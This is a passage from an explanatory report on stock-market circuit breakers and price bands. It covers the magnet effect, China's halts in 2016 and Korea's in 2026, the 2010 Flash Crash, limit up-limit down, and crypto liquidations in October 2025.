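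Higher volatility makes a price more likely to reach the threshold. If price moves follow a normal distribution and the trading day lasts six and a half hours, a price one percentage point above the threshold has about a 23% chance of touching it within half an hour when daily volatility is 3%. At 6% volatility, the chance is about 55%. If the prospect of a halt caused that rise in volatility, the magnet effect would be the difference between the two chances. Tests for the effect in market data have to account for the 23% baseline, because a price close to a threshold will often reach it without a magnet effect.

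In the model, a tighter threshold makes very large gaps between the day's highest and lowest prices rarer, almost mechanically, since prices can't move while the market is closed. But medium-sized gaps and days of very high volatility become more common. An exchange that sets its threshold using data from a period without halts will also underestimate how often the breaker will trip.

The *Journal of Finance* version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reports two more signs of an approaching halt. Trading volume jumps, and returns become more negatively skewed, meaning that large sudden falls become more likely than equally large rises. The 2017 draft found only welfare losses from halts, because a halt prevents people from sharing risk, for example by selling shares to someone better able to bear a fall. In the published version, a halt can do good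 on balance when much of the trading is irrational speculation, because it stops people from betting on mistaken beliefs.

### When a halt can stop a rush

Chen and colleagues deliberately started with a market that works well, where any interruption is likely to do harm, but the case for halts concerns markets that have stopped working well. Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein argued in 1991 that a sudden flood of orders can drive away the buyers a falling market needs. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) summarises the reasoning. When prices move very fast, investors who know roughly what a share is worth can't tell at what price their order will go through, so they withdraw. A pause lets them see the waiting orders, as the Brady report had argued, so they can return with less risk.

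Sellers may also rush because they fear that others will sell first. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models this as something like a bank run. Investors can sell in an early or a late period, and a shock in either period may leave many of them needing cash at once. A dealer buys whatever they sell, at a price that falls with each sale. Some investors who don't need cash sell early anyway, to get ahead of the others in case a shock comes later. If no shock comes, those early sales were a waste, and a halt in the early period would have prevented them.

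An exchange can't tell investors who need cash now from those who only fear that others will sell later. In Bongaerts and colleagues' model, the best threshold therefore depends on how likely each kind of shock is. If an immediate need for cash is likely, the threshold should be loose so that people can trade. If a later shock is moderately likely, many people sell early for no good reason, and a tight threshold helps. But a tight threshold is dangerous when a later shock is possible but unlikely, because it limits how far the price can fall against people who sell early. Selling early then becomes cheap insurance, so more people do it. A tight threshold can therefore stop a rush to sell or start one, and the exchange would have to estimate both probabilities before a crisis to know which.

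### Tests of the magnet effect

Tests have given mixed results. Sifat and Mohamad point out that most of them concern price limits on single shares or futures, because market-wide halts are rare. Many early tests also used only one price per day, which cannot show what traders did in the minutes before a halt. Jian and colleagues list three studies that found no magnet effect and more that did. One study that found the effect examined traders' behaviour on the New York Stock Exchange in October 1997, and its results fit the SEC staff's suspicion.

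With few halts to study, Chen and his co-authors measured how far the market was from the next threshold at every moment. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey's article for MIT's business school, describes the test, which used records of individual trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the distance to the threshold shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume went up and returns became more negatively skewed, all as the model predicts. But a market near its threshold has just fallen a long way, and large falls tend to bring volatility and heavy trading whether or not a halt is close. The results are therefore encouraging for the model, but they don't show how much of the volatility the halt rule caused.

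The halts of March 2020 are weaker evidence for this effect than they seem. Kodres, in a review for the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the threshold. But the official index lags behind prices just after the opening, when three of the four halts came, and its fall will seem to accelerate as it catches up. Only the halt of 18 March followed a decline long enough to test the idea. The World Federation of Exchanges found that selling pressure eased after the halts, but that doesn't settle the question, because the prospect of a halt could speed the fall and the halt itself could then calm the market.

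### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China's trading halts in January 2016 are the best-known example of halts that may have made things worse. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, fell 45% between June and August 2015. The securities regulator responded with a market-wide circuit breaker that took effect on 1 January 2016. A move of 5% in either direction from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the rest of the day.

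On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. and trading halted for 15 minutes. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the 5% halt came at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening, and the 7% closure came at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day. The market had lost more than 10% in the four trading days the rule was in force.

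Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, traders knew after the first halt that the market might soon close until the next day, and they had 15 minutes to prepare their sales. On 7 January, closure meant losing almost a whole day of trading, the situation in which the model by Chen and colleagues predicts the strongest magnet effect. The timing fits that effect very well, but it would also fit a market that was simply falling fast.

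Jian and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index fell towards a threshold, neither ordinary volatility nor the chance that the next price move would be downward changed much. But the chance of a price jump, a sudden break in the path of prices, rose significantly. Orders to trade immediately also increased, while the supply of waiting orders to meet them did not. The team then examined a period without the rule in which the index moved far enough to have triggered a halt. In that period, the distance to where the threshold would have been had no significant effect on the chance of a jump.

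This is better evidence than most, because it includes a comparison. Its apparent disagreement with Chen and colleagues on volatility may be mostly about definitions, because Jian's group removed jumps from their measure of volatility before testing it. The main weakness is that the evidence covers only two days with halts, in one country. The argument also depends on the claim that no major economic news arrived during those four days, because bad news would produce jumps too.

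### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has had far more cases. Its main share index, the KOSPI, rose from 4,214 at the end of 2025 to a record close of 9,114.55 on 22 June 2026. By 6 November it had fallen below 5,000. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, two chipmakers that depend heavily on AI spending, make up about half of the index's value.

Korea's market-wide circuit breaker has three levels, at falls of 8%, 15% and 20% from the previous close. It triggers only when the index has stayed at or beyond a level for one minute. A fall of 8% stops trading for 20 minutes, during which investors may cancel orders but not enter new ones, followed by ten minutes of auction trading. A fall of 20% ends the day's trading.

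The exchange also has a smaller breaker, the sidecar, which disconnects the share market from some of the trading driven by futures. If KOSPI 200 futures move 5% from the previous close and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading in the direction of the move for five minutes. Program trading means computer-placed orders for many shares at once, often linked to futures prices. Futures trading and ordinary share orders continue.

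The 8% circuit breaker halted trading on the KOSPI 11 times between the start of the year and 6 November, compared with six times in all earlier years combined.

| Halt | Date | Time | Fall when trading stopped | Fall at the close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Before June, almost certainly including 4 March | – | 8% or more | More than 10.84% on 4 March |
| 3 | 8 June | Just after the opening | More than 8% | Less than 10.84% |
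| 4 | 23 June | 2:33 p.m. | 8.07% | About 10%, at the close or at the day's lowest point |
| 5 | 26 June | 12:10 p.m. | More than 8% | 5.81% |
| 6 | 7 July | 1:51 p.m. | 8.03% | Less than 10.84% |
| 7 | 13 July | 1:28 p.m. | More than 8% | Less than 10.84% |
| 8 | 28 July | 10:13 a.m. | 8.02% | 10.84% |
| 9 | 29 July | – | 8% or more | – |
| 10 | 15 October | 12:38 p.m. | 8.00% | 7.57% |
| 11 | 6 November | 9:03 a.m. | 8.52% | 6.02% |

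Dashes mark figures that the table's press sources did not give. The upper limits of 10.84% follow from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market*, an editorial that called the fall on 28 July the second-steepest of the year up to then, after 4 March. The figure for 23 June comes from The Korea Times' *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips* (2026), which reported a fall of more than 910 points that day. The closing figure for 15 October is the least certain because its source, UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), summarises another outlet's report.

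Published counts of the halts differ by one. Reports based on the Korea Exchange's announcements agree with one another. NewsTomato's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커…올해 네번째 발동* (2026) lists 23 June as the fourth halt of the year, NewsTomato's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (2026) lists 28 July as the eighth, and the Seoul Shinmun newspaper's *코스피·코스닥 동반 ‘서킷’… 하이닉스 -11%·삼성전기 -16% 폭락* (이, 2026) counts ten up to 15 October. For 6 November, the Yonhap news agency's own reports differ. Its Korean-language report, in 세계일보's *코스피, 8%대 급락에 서킷브레이커…20분간 매매중단후 재개*, lists the halt as the eleventh, while its English-language report, in The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), lists it as the tenth. The difference probably comes from a slip in July. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), a Yonhap report of the 13 July halt,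 is tagged as the seventh of the year, and The Korea Times also reported the 28 July halt as the seventh.

The sidecar tripped much more often. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counted 49 activations on the KOSPI by 23 September, some of them triggered by price rises, compared with 26 in all of 2008. At least five more followed by 23 November, bringing the total to at least 54. 이, in *'검은 목요일' 코스피·코스닥 8%대 급락…서킷브레이커 발동* for Newspim, reported one on 15 October, and The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported one on 5 November. Another came the next day, half an hour after the market-wide halt. International Business Times' *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026) reported two more, on 20 and 23 November.

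Critics have made the magnet argument about the sidecar too. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports their view that investors hurry to place orders before the suspension, and that orders pile up during the five minutes and flood in afterwards. On both 28 and 29 July, the sidecar tripped early in the day and prices kept falling until the whole market halted. On 15 October, the sidecar tripped at 9:07 a.m. and the market halted three and a half hours later. These cases show that the sidecar doesn't reliably stop a fall, but they don't show that it makes prices fall faster. It blocks only program orders, so most investors have no reason to fear being locked in by it. There were also 54 sidecars and only 11 halts, so most sidecars did not lead to a halt.

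### Leveraged funds, a rival explanation

On 27 May, Korean firms launched 16 funds that promise twice the daily return of Samsung Electronics or SK hynix. Such a fund has to sell when the share it tracks falls. Suppose investors put in 100 and the fund uses borrowing or derivatives to hold 200 worth of shares. If the share falls 10%, the holding is worth 180, and subtracting the 100 borrowed leaves investors with 80. Twice 80 is 160, so the fund has to sell 20 to restore its promised ratio. In general, it sells twice the investors' money before the fall, multiplied by the percentage fall, and it buys by the same formula after a rise.

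The Korea JoongAng Daily put the assets of the four largest funds at nearly 9 trillion won ($6 billion) less than two months after the launch. A 10% fall in both shares would force funds of that size to sell about 1.8 trillion won worth of them. For comparison, foreign investors had sold a net 2.9 trillion won of KOSPI shares by the early afternoon of 15 October. The two companies make up half the index, so the forced sales also pull down the KOSPI. Portfolio insurance created the same feedback in 1987, and this feedback can occur without a halt rule.

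The newspaper counted 18 sidecars in the almost five months of the year before the funds launched and 17 in the less than two months afterwards. The head of the Financial Supervisory Service, one of the country's two financial regulators, said he regretted approving them, and the authorities raised the deposit that investors need. But the funds arrived near the top of a steep rally, when the market was already volatile. Lee Bo-mi of the Korea Institute of Finance thought their influence was fading by July as less new money came in. Funds of this kind also generally trade near the end of the day, so they can do more to deepen a fall at the close than to speed up one at 9:03 in the morning.

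### What the Korean record can show

The KOSPI halts have no comparison group, because every KOSPI share was under the same rules and the Kosdaq, the country's second market, has its own sidecar and circuit breaker and halted on some of the same days. There was also bad news each time. The 8 June halt followed a slump in American chip shares and a strong US jobs report, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). CNA's *South Korea's KOSPI tumbles 8%, triggering circuit breakers for sixth time* (2026) linked the 7 July halt to doubts about whether AI-related earnings would last. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026) attributed the November halt to an American election result that investors expected to slow the building of data centres.

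The number of halts is not evidence of a magnet effect either, because volatility alone could produce it. If price moves within a day followed a normal distribution, a market with a daily volatility of 2% would be down 8% at some point in the day about once in 16,000 days, or once in 63 years. At a volatility of 4%, this would happen about one day in 22, or 11 times a year. Real markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution allows, so at 2% volatility such falls would certainly happen more often than once in 63 years. Still, doubling the volatility can make an emergency breaker trip routinely, even if the rule stays the same. The American thresholds of the 1990s tightened as prices rose, and the Korean one has in effect tightened as the market became more volatile.

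The closing prices also don't show whether there is a magnet effect. If the effect pushed prices too low, we would expect them to recover after the halt. Of the four days with exact closing figures, the index finished above its level at the halt on three and well below it on one. But three or more recoveries in four would happen 31% of the time even if prices were as likely to rise as to fall after a halt. A useful study would need trade-by-trade records of the minutes before each halt, and a comparison with falls of similar speed that were nowhere near a threshold.

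### Designing halts that do not invite a rush

Wider spacing is the remedy with the clearest support. Hui Chen told Vereckey that a threshold should suit the normal volatility of its market, so China's should have been wider than America's, not tighter. The gap between the first threshold and the next also matters. Under the same normal distribution, a market with a daily volatility of 3% and half the trading day left after a halt has about a 35% chance of falling the two further percentage points that separated China's thresholds. Its chance of falling the seven points between Korea's first two is about one in 1,000. At a volatility of 6%, the chances are 64% and 10%. Investors therefore have much less reason to rush to sell after the first halt under the Korean rule. However, wide spacing lets losses, and the payments due on them, grow larger before trading pauses.

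If Chen and colleagues are right that people sell early to avoid being locked in, the length of the halt is at least as important, and prices should fall fastest near the level that ends the day's trading. The American evidence from 1997 and the Chinese closures both involve halts of that kind. An exchange could keep the first halt short and set the level that ends the day's trading where the market is very unlikely to reach it, as the American and Korean rules now do in normal times.

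A fixed percentage threshold can't stay suitable when volatility changes as much as Korea's did. An exchange could instead set the threshold at, for example, four times recent daily volatility, which would be 8% when volatility is 2% and 16% when it is 4%. This would keep the breaker from tripping routinely, but it would also let the market fall furthest before a halt in the most turbulent periods, when a failure to pay is most likely.

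Exchanges could also stop relying on price alone to trigger halts. Chen sees no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market in the data from March 2020 and thinks it would probably have coped without the halts, so he wants exchanges to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. According to Sifat and Mohamad, Ananth Madhavan made a similar proposal in 1992, to tie the trigger to recent trading volume and spreads, and to switch to auctions instead of stopping trading altogether. Exchanges would then not interrupt a fall caused by bad news if there were plenty of willing buyers. But a trigger based on volatility or spreads might create its own magnet effect, because fear of a halt could make prices more volatile and dealers more cautious, pushing volatility and spreads towards the threshold.

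Complicated triggers are also harder to predict. Traders can't rush to trade ahead of a threshold they can't locate, but they may worry about a halt over a much wider range of prices. Firms also lose the advance warning that the Brady report counted as a benefit. In *Breaking news*, a study of S&P 500 futures, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) weighed the appeal of simple, transparent rules against the distortions and bad incentives they create. They found that prices mostly overshot their fundamental value, so a pause might help.

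An exchange can also weaken the motive for early selling by never stopping trade. Hong Kong's mechanism lets a share keep trading within a price band for five minutes, so an investor who needs cash can still sell if someone will buy within the band.

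## Price bands and pauses for single securities

Most trading halts stop one share or fund for a few minutes. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) estimates that American exchanges do this about 29 times on an ordinary day, so there are far more cases to study than with market-wide halts. But a share's price is tied to the prices of futures, options and funds, and to the price of the same share on other exchanges. Stopping trading in only one of them can break those ties just when traders most need them, a problem that stopping everything avoids.

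### The crash of 6 May 2010

The market-wide rule did not stop the Flash Crash. A five-second pause interrupted trading in index futures, but the exchanges had no common pause for single shares. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and stock market regulators, reconstructs the sequence of events.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
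| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of these futures, start selling them, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange pauses the futures |
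| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:45 to 3:00 | Hundreds of single shares and funds trade at extreme prices, then recover |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes |

The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Much of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth, not from the plentiful buyers that high volume normally suggests. The program responded to the volume by selling faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts. By 2:45 the waiting orders to buy futures had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

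The worst disruption in single shares came after the futures had begun to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far. These were also circuit breakers, and each made sense for the firm using it. But many tripped at about the same time while the exchanges stayed open, so sell orders kept arriving after the buyers had left. Staff at the firms then had to check whether the prices were errors and whether their systems could cope. They also worried that the exchanges might later cancel some trades, leaving a firm that had bought in one place and sold in another with only one of the two trades. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market altogether.

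Orders to sell at any price were then filled against "stub quotes", placeholder offers that dealers posted far from the market price to satisfy a duty to quote at all times. Accenture shares, worth about $40 a few minutes earlier, traded at one cent. Other shares traded at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades after the close, but they did not cancel sales made at half the earlier price.

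Over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. A 10% band around that price would therefore have blocked less than 2% of the trading, including all of the absurd trades.

### How much the five-second pause explains

The futures reached their low at the moment of the pause. The pause could plausibly have caused the recovery, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. Many investors leave stop orders, which instruct a broker to sell once the price falls to a set level. In a thin market, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. IFM (2011), a study from the Institute for Financial Markets, explains that the exchange's software paused trading when filling the waiting stop orders would have taken the price outside a permitted range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could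 take place.

This loop seems to have started. CME Group, which owns the exchange, wrote in a letter published by the SEC that the futures fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and that stop orders accounted for the last 6 points, in 5 milliseconds. It also testified that the futures reopened at about 1,056.50 and then rose more than 40 points, or nearly 4%. CME Group had a stake in the success of its own device, but the joint report also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause.

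The pause did not stop the large seller. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 or so over the next six minutes while prices were rising. Buyers with enough money to absorb these sales must have been available. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Andrei Kirilenko and co-authors using the exchange's records of individual trades, attributes the recovery to "fundamental buyers", who buy to hold rather than to resell within minutes. They may have needed only a few seconds without price changes, or they may have been about to buy anyway, since the futures were already more than 5% cheaper than at 2:41.

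A short pause does not reliably reverse a fall in prices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Halted by ‘Circuit Breaker’* (1990), S&P 500 futures fell 5 points soon after the opening on 3 August 1990, and the exchange halted them for two minutes. After the halt, they kept falling to within a tenth of a point of a 12-point loss, then rallied. Iraq had invaded Kuwait the day before, so sellers had a reason to think shares were worth less. A pause is more useful when prices fall because there are temporarily too few buyers. In 2010, the pause probably prevented stop orders from causing a further plunge of unknown size, and the buyers who arrived afterwards probably produced the recovery.

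### The limit up-limit down rule

After the crash, the exchanges first adopted a simple circuit breaker for single shares. If a large company's share price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. Because the breaker was triggered only after a trade had happened, the first seller could still get a terrible price. In 2012 the SEC approved its replacement, limit up-limit down, which blocks such trades before they happen.

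1. A central processor averages the prices of a share's trades over the last five minutes. This average is the reference price. To avoid constant small changes, the processor updates it only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and at most every 30 seconds.
2. It sets a price band around the reference price. For shares above $3, the band is 5% either way for large companies and some heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. It is 20% for shares between $0.75 and $3, and for cheaper shares the smaller of 15 cents and 75%.
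3. No exchange may execute a trade outside the band.
4. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell drops to the bottom of the band, the share enters a "limit state". The same happens if the highest bid rises to the top. Trading within the band can continue.
5. If traders fill or cancel all the orders at the limit within 15 seconds, normal trading resumes. Otherwise the share's listing exchange declares a five-minute pause, which applies everywhere.
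6. The listing exchange reopens the share with an auction, and the auction price becomes the new reference price.

Suppose a large company's share has averaged $50 over the last five minutes, so its band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. Someone sends an order to sell 10,000 shares at any price, but buyers want only 6,000 at $47.50 or more. In May 2010 the remaining 4,000 could have sold for $40, or for one cent. Under the present rule they wait at $47.50. If buyers don't take them within 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes while new orders arrive for an auction. If the auction sets a price of $48.40, the new band runs from $45.98 to $50.82.

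The band therefore limits how far a single trade can be from recent prices, but it doesn't limit how far a share can fall. A steadily falling price is below its five-minute average by about the amount it falls in two and a half minutes. A share falling 1% a minute would stay about 2.5% below that average, or at most about 3.5% below the reference price because of the delay in updating. It would lose 26% in half an hour without ever touching a 5% band. The rule caps the loss from selling when there are almost no buyers, but it leaves the tail of the exceedance curve for losses from owning the share almost unchanged. Market-wide halts have the same limitation for the market as a whole.

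*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) links this choice of reference price to the kind of trouble an exchange wants to catch. A fixed reference, such as yesterday's close, mostly catches falls that build up over the day, often because of news about the company. A moving reference catches sudden jumps, including those caused by typing errors and faulty programs. It also limits how fast prices can move, since a share can fall a long way only if buyers and sellers keep agreeing on lower prices.

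### 24 August 2015

The new rule had its hardest early test on the morning of Monday, August 24, 2015, after fear about China's economy had pushed share prices down around the world. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), by SEC staff, describes the events in detail. S&P 500 futures had fallen 5%, their overnight limit, and the exchange paused them from 9:25 until the stock market opened at 9:30. The index fund SPY opened down 5.2%, was down 7.8% by 9:35, and was back above its opening price by 9:40.

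The rule triggered nearly 1,300 pauses that day in fewer than 500 securities. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,058 pauses in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds, and 220 pauses in other securities. Four fifths of exchange-traded products had no pauses, and the 327 that did averaged more than three each.

An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Dealers keep the fund's price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. If the basket is worth $50 per fund share and the fund trades at $49, a dealer can buy the fund, sell the shares in the basket and keep almost a dollar. To do this safely, the dealer needs to know the current value of the shares in the basket and be able to trade them.

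That morning dealers often could do neither. The New York Stock Exchange opened many shares late, as it would again in March 2020, and by 9:35 only 38% of its S&P 500 companies had started trading there. Pauses then interrupted trading in other shares and in the funds themselves. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings. The late openings also kept the official index too high. It showed a fall of only 5.2%, while the shares in it were down about 8% at their latest prices on any exchange, so the fall did not trigger the market-wide halt at 7%.

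WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016) argues that the repeated pauses kept the market from agreeing on what the shares were worth. WisdomTree sells such funds, so it had reason to blame the exchanges, but it gives the example of one of its American funds, which traded in an orderly way even though the Japanese shares it held were not trading at that hour. Dealers could estimate the fund's value from the closing prices in Tokyo. A fully closed market may be easier to work around than one in which parts stop and start unpredictably.

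Three funds that tracked the same index allow a better comparison. *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), a study for the SEC by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, found that SPY and a Vanguard fund stayed relatively close to the futures price, with spreads about six times wider than usual. The third fund, from iShares, had two pauses and strayed far from the futures price. Between the pauses, its spread reached more than 250 times its normal width. All three funds held essentially the same shares, so uncertainty about those shares can't explain the difference.

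But the pauses may have been a symptom rather than the cause. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that pauses followed a burst of trading and a withdrawal of the dealers who usually supply prices. Late openings can't fully explain the funds' discounts either. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, pointed to the regulator's case study of a fund that holds Nasdaq-100 companies. That fund traded about as far below the value of its holdings as the iShares fund did, even though none of the shares it held were listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

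The pauses probably delayed the recovery more than they caused the falls. Nadig notes that 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. Suppose a fund worth $50 fell to $40 in the first minutes. The bands were double their usual width at the opening, so a 5% band became 10%, and the fund could rise only to $44 before it reached the limit. If it reopened at $44 after a pause, the next limit would be $48.40. The fund would need two pauses, lasting at least ten minutes in total, to return to $50, which dealers already knew was the right price. Limits on reopening prices at NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most of these funds, made this worse by leaving some orders unfilled, according to SEC findings quoted in The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

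### What the exchanges changed afterwards

Most pauses had come in securities that did not trade in their opening auction. For these securities, the rule had used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer as its first reference price. If a fund closed at $50 on Friday, and on Monday the best bid was $30 and the best offer $50, the reference price was $40. The doubled band therefore blocked a reasonable trade at $48. Since July 2016 the rule has used the previous close instead, which would give a band of $45 to $55 in this example.

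This reduced the number of pauses in such securities, but Cornerstone's later analysis for the SEC found that another kind of blockage partly replaced them. If the fund is worth $44 on Monday, the best buyer might bid $43, but nobody is allowed to sell at that price because it is below the band's lower limit of $45. As long as the lowest offer stays above $45, there is no limit state and so no automatic pause. The exchanges call this a "straddle state", and it can last all day. Between August 2014 and the end of 2016, about 141 straddle states a day lasted five minutes or more, nearly five times the usual number of pauses. The listing exchange may declare a pause to end one, but up to late 2016 no exchange had done so.

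The harm is usually small, because most of these securities rarely trade. No trades occurred in more than three quarters of the long straddle states. But the change shows a trade-off in choosing a reference price. A recent quote can be very wrong, while yesterday's close can be out of date, especially on a morning when the whole market has fallen.

The process for reopening also needed fixing. ICI, the American funds' trade body, observed that the rule stopped trading in a security on every exchange at once but had no procedure for the exchanges to restart it together. In January 2017 the SEC approved an amendment that made other exchanges wait until the listing exchange had reopened the security. Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan ‘Clearly Erroneous’ Revamp* (2016) reported that the large exchange companies also planned to align their rules for cancelling trades, to bring more buyers and sellers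 back after a pause. Fear of cancelled trades was one reason firms withdrew from the market in 2010.

When trading in a fund pauses, trading in options on that fund stops too. Cornerstone suggested studying whether the options need to stop when other funds tracking the same index are still trading, and whether a fund should pause while most of the shares it holds are trading normally. Both questions concern which links between securities a circuit breaker should leave in place. Resolving them requires a rule that takes more than one security into account.

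### Statistical evidence on pauses and bands

In Europe, a pause usually replaces continuous trading with an auction. In a study for the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, Guillaumie and colleagues examined pauses between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 securities and other instruments. They found that after a pause volatility was significantly lower and spreads were wider, and that the pause did not impair the market's ability to find an appropriate price.

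The lower volatility is the least surprising of these results, because pauses come at extreme moments and volatility tends to subside after such moments whether or not trading stops. The wider spreads are harder to explain this way, since markets usually calm down. They are consistent with the evidence from March 2020 that trading conditions are worse at first after a halt.

Many shares in the European data trade on a main exchange and on smaller "satellite" exchanges, which may stay open when the main one pauses. Guillaumie and colleagues found that trading on the satellites nearly stopped during these pauses, even without a common rule requiring it, because investors waited for the main exchange's auction price. They call this a "hidden" circuit breaker.

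American investors did not wait in 2010, most likely because many of their orders followed fixed instructions. A person who sees that the main exchange has paused can hold back, but a stop order placed weeks earlier goes wherever the broker's software sends it. Informal coordination therefore works only if everyone knows which market leads and the orders come from people or programs able to wait. Where a large share of activity runs on fixed instructions, the rules have to require a common pause.

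Neither finding shows whether bands make extreme moves rarer or smaller. *Prices and Price Limits* (Brogaard and Roshak, 2016) comes closest to testing this. The exchanges introduced limit up-limit down in stages, so for a time only some American shares had bands. The paper used this difference to estimate the effect of the bands, and found that extreme price moves became less frequent and less severe. A magnet effect, in which traders rush towards the bands, should have made extreme moves more frequent. The result therefore suggests that any magnet effect is weak when the pause lasts only five minutes.

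This is the best evidence that a market breaker limits extreme price moves, but it has three weaknesses. First, part of the effect is mechanical. A rule that forbids trades more than 5% from the recent average must reduce sudden moves larger than that, even if the share reaches the same price ten minutes later. Second, the shares without bands still had the older breaker, which tripped after a move of 10% for large companies but only after 30% or more for smaller ones, so the comparison is between two kinds of protection. Third, the exchanges phased the rule in mostly during 2013, a calm year. In the first severe test, in August 2015, trouble arose in the links between shares, which no study of separate shares in quiet markets would have revealed.

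### Hong Kong's band without a pause

In 2016, Hong Kong's exchange introduced a mechanism that limits price moves in large companies' shares without stopping trading. The exchange compares each potential trade with the share's price five minutes earlier. If the trade would be more than 10% above or below that price, the exchange rejects it and starts a five-minute cooling-off period, during which trading continues but only within 10% of the earlier price.

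The American limit state works in much the same way, but it lasts 15 seconds and may lead to a full trading halt. Keeping the market open for the whole five minutes gives investors less reason to rush. It also gives dealers in funds and options a current price to work from, which they lacked in August 2015.

The advantage disappears when the band excludes the right price. If bad news has made the $50 share worth $40, nobody will pay $45 for it. Sellers queue at the bottom of the band and trading effectively stops, though the market still displays a price that no seller can get. An American-style pause ends with an auction, which gathers orders and can set the new price in one step. Hong Kong's design therefore suits a sudden shortage of buyers better than it suits bad news, and an exchange can't tell in the first seconds which one it faces.

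### Linked venues without a common halt

Crypto assets trade on many venues, and no rule can halt trading on all of them when prices crash. On 10 October 2025, crypto prices fell sharply after President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. According to the data firm CoinGlass, venues forcibly closed about $19 billion of traders' positions over the next 24 hours, the largest such total on record at the time. The money lost was much smaller, because this figure counts the full size of the positions.

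Because traders had borrowed money, forced sales led to more forced sales. A trader who deposits $5 to control $100 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls 5%. To protect itself, the venue automatically sells the position shortly before the deposit runs out. That sale pushes the price down further, which triggers the sale of the next trader's position. These traders had seconds to find cash, while futures traders in 1987 had until the next payment deadline.

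The venues had emergency rules, but each venue's rules protected only that venue. When a venue can't find a buyer at an adequate price in a forced sale, it first covers the loss from an insurance fund. If that is not enough, it may use "auto-deleveraging", which means closing the positions of traders who are making money to offset those of traders who can't pay. Suppose a firm owns $100 of a token on one venue and has bet $100 against the same token on another, so that a price change costs it nothing. If the second venue closes the bet, the firm is exposed to the falling price and may sell its token on the first venue, which adds to the selling there.

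Binance, the largest venue, also valued customers' deposits at its own market's prices. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents there while staying close to a dollar elsewhere, so traders who had used it as security lost positions because of a local shortage of buyers. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation to customers affected by the fall of this token and two others. The stale S&P 500 index of August 2015 caused the opposite error, because a breaker that should have tripped did not. In both cases, an automatic rule relied on prices from one exchange when better ones were available.

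The comparison with shares is imperfect, mainly because crypto venues differ from stock exchanges in many other ways. They allow far more borrowing, trade through nights and weekends, and have no listing exchange whose auction could restart a token everywhere. A common halt might not have reduced the losses much, because traders who owed more than they had would still have owed it afterwards. A halt at a single venue could have made the losses worse by sending the selling to the others. CME Group (2010) asked American regulators for uniform price limits across shares and the contracts based on them, and a few regulators can order such limits in those markets. Crypto venues operate under many governments, and some run on software that no company fully controls, so it is not clear who could impose a common halt on them.

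## Cutting off electricity users to save the grid

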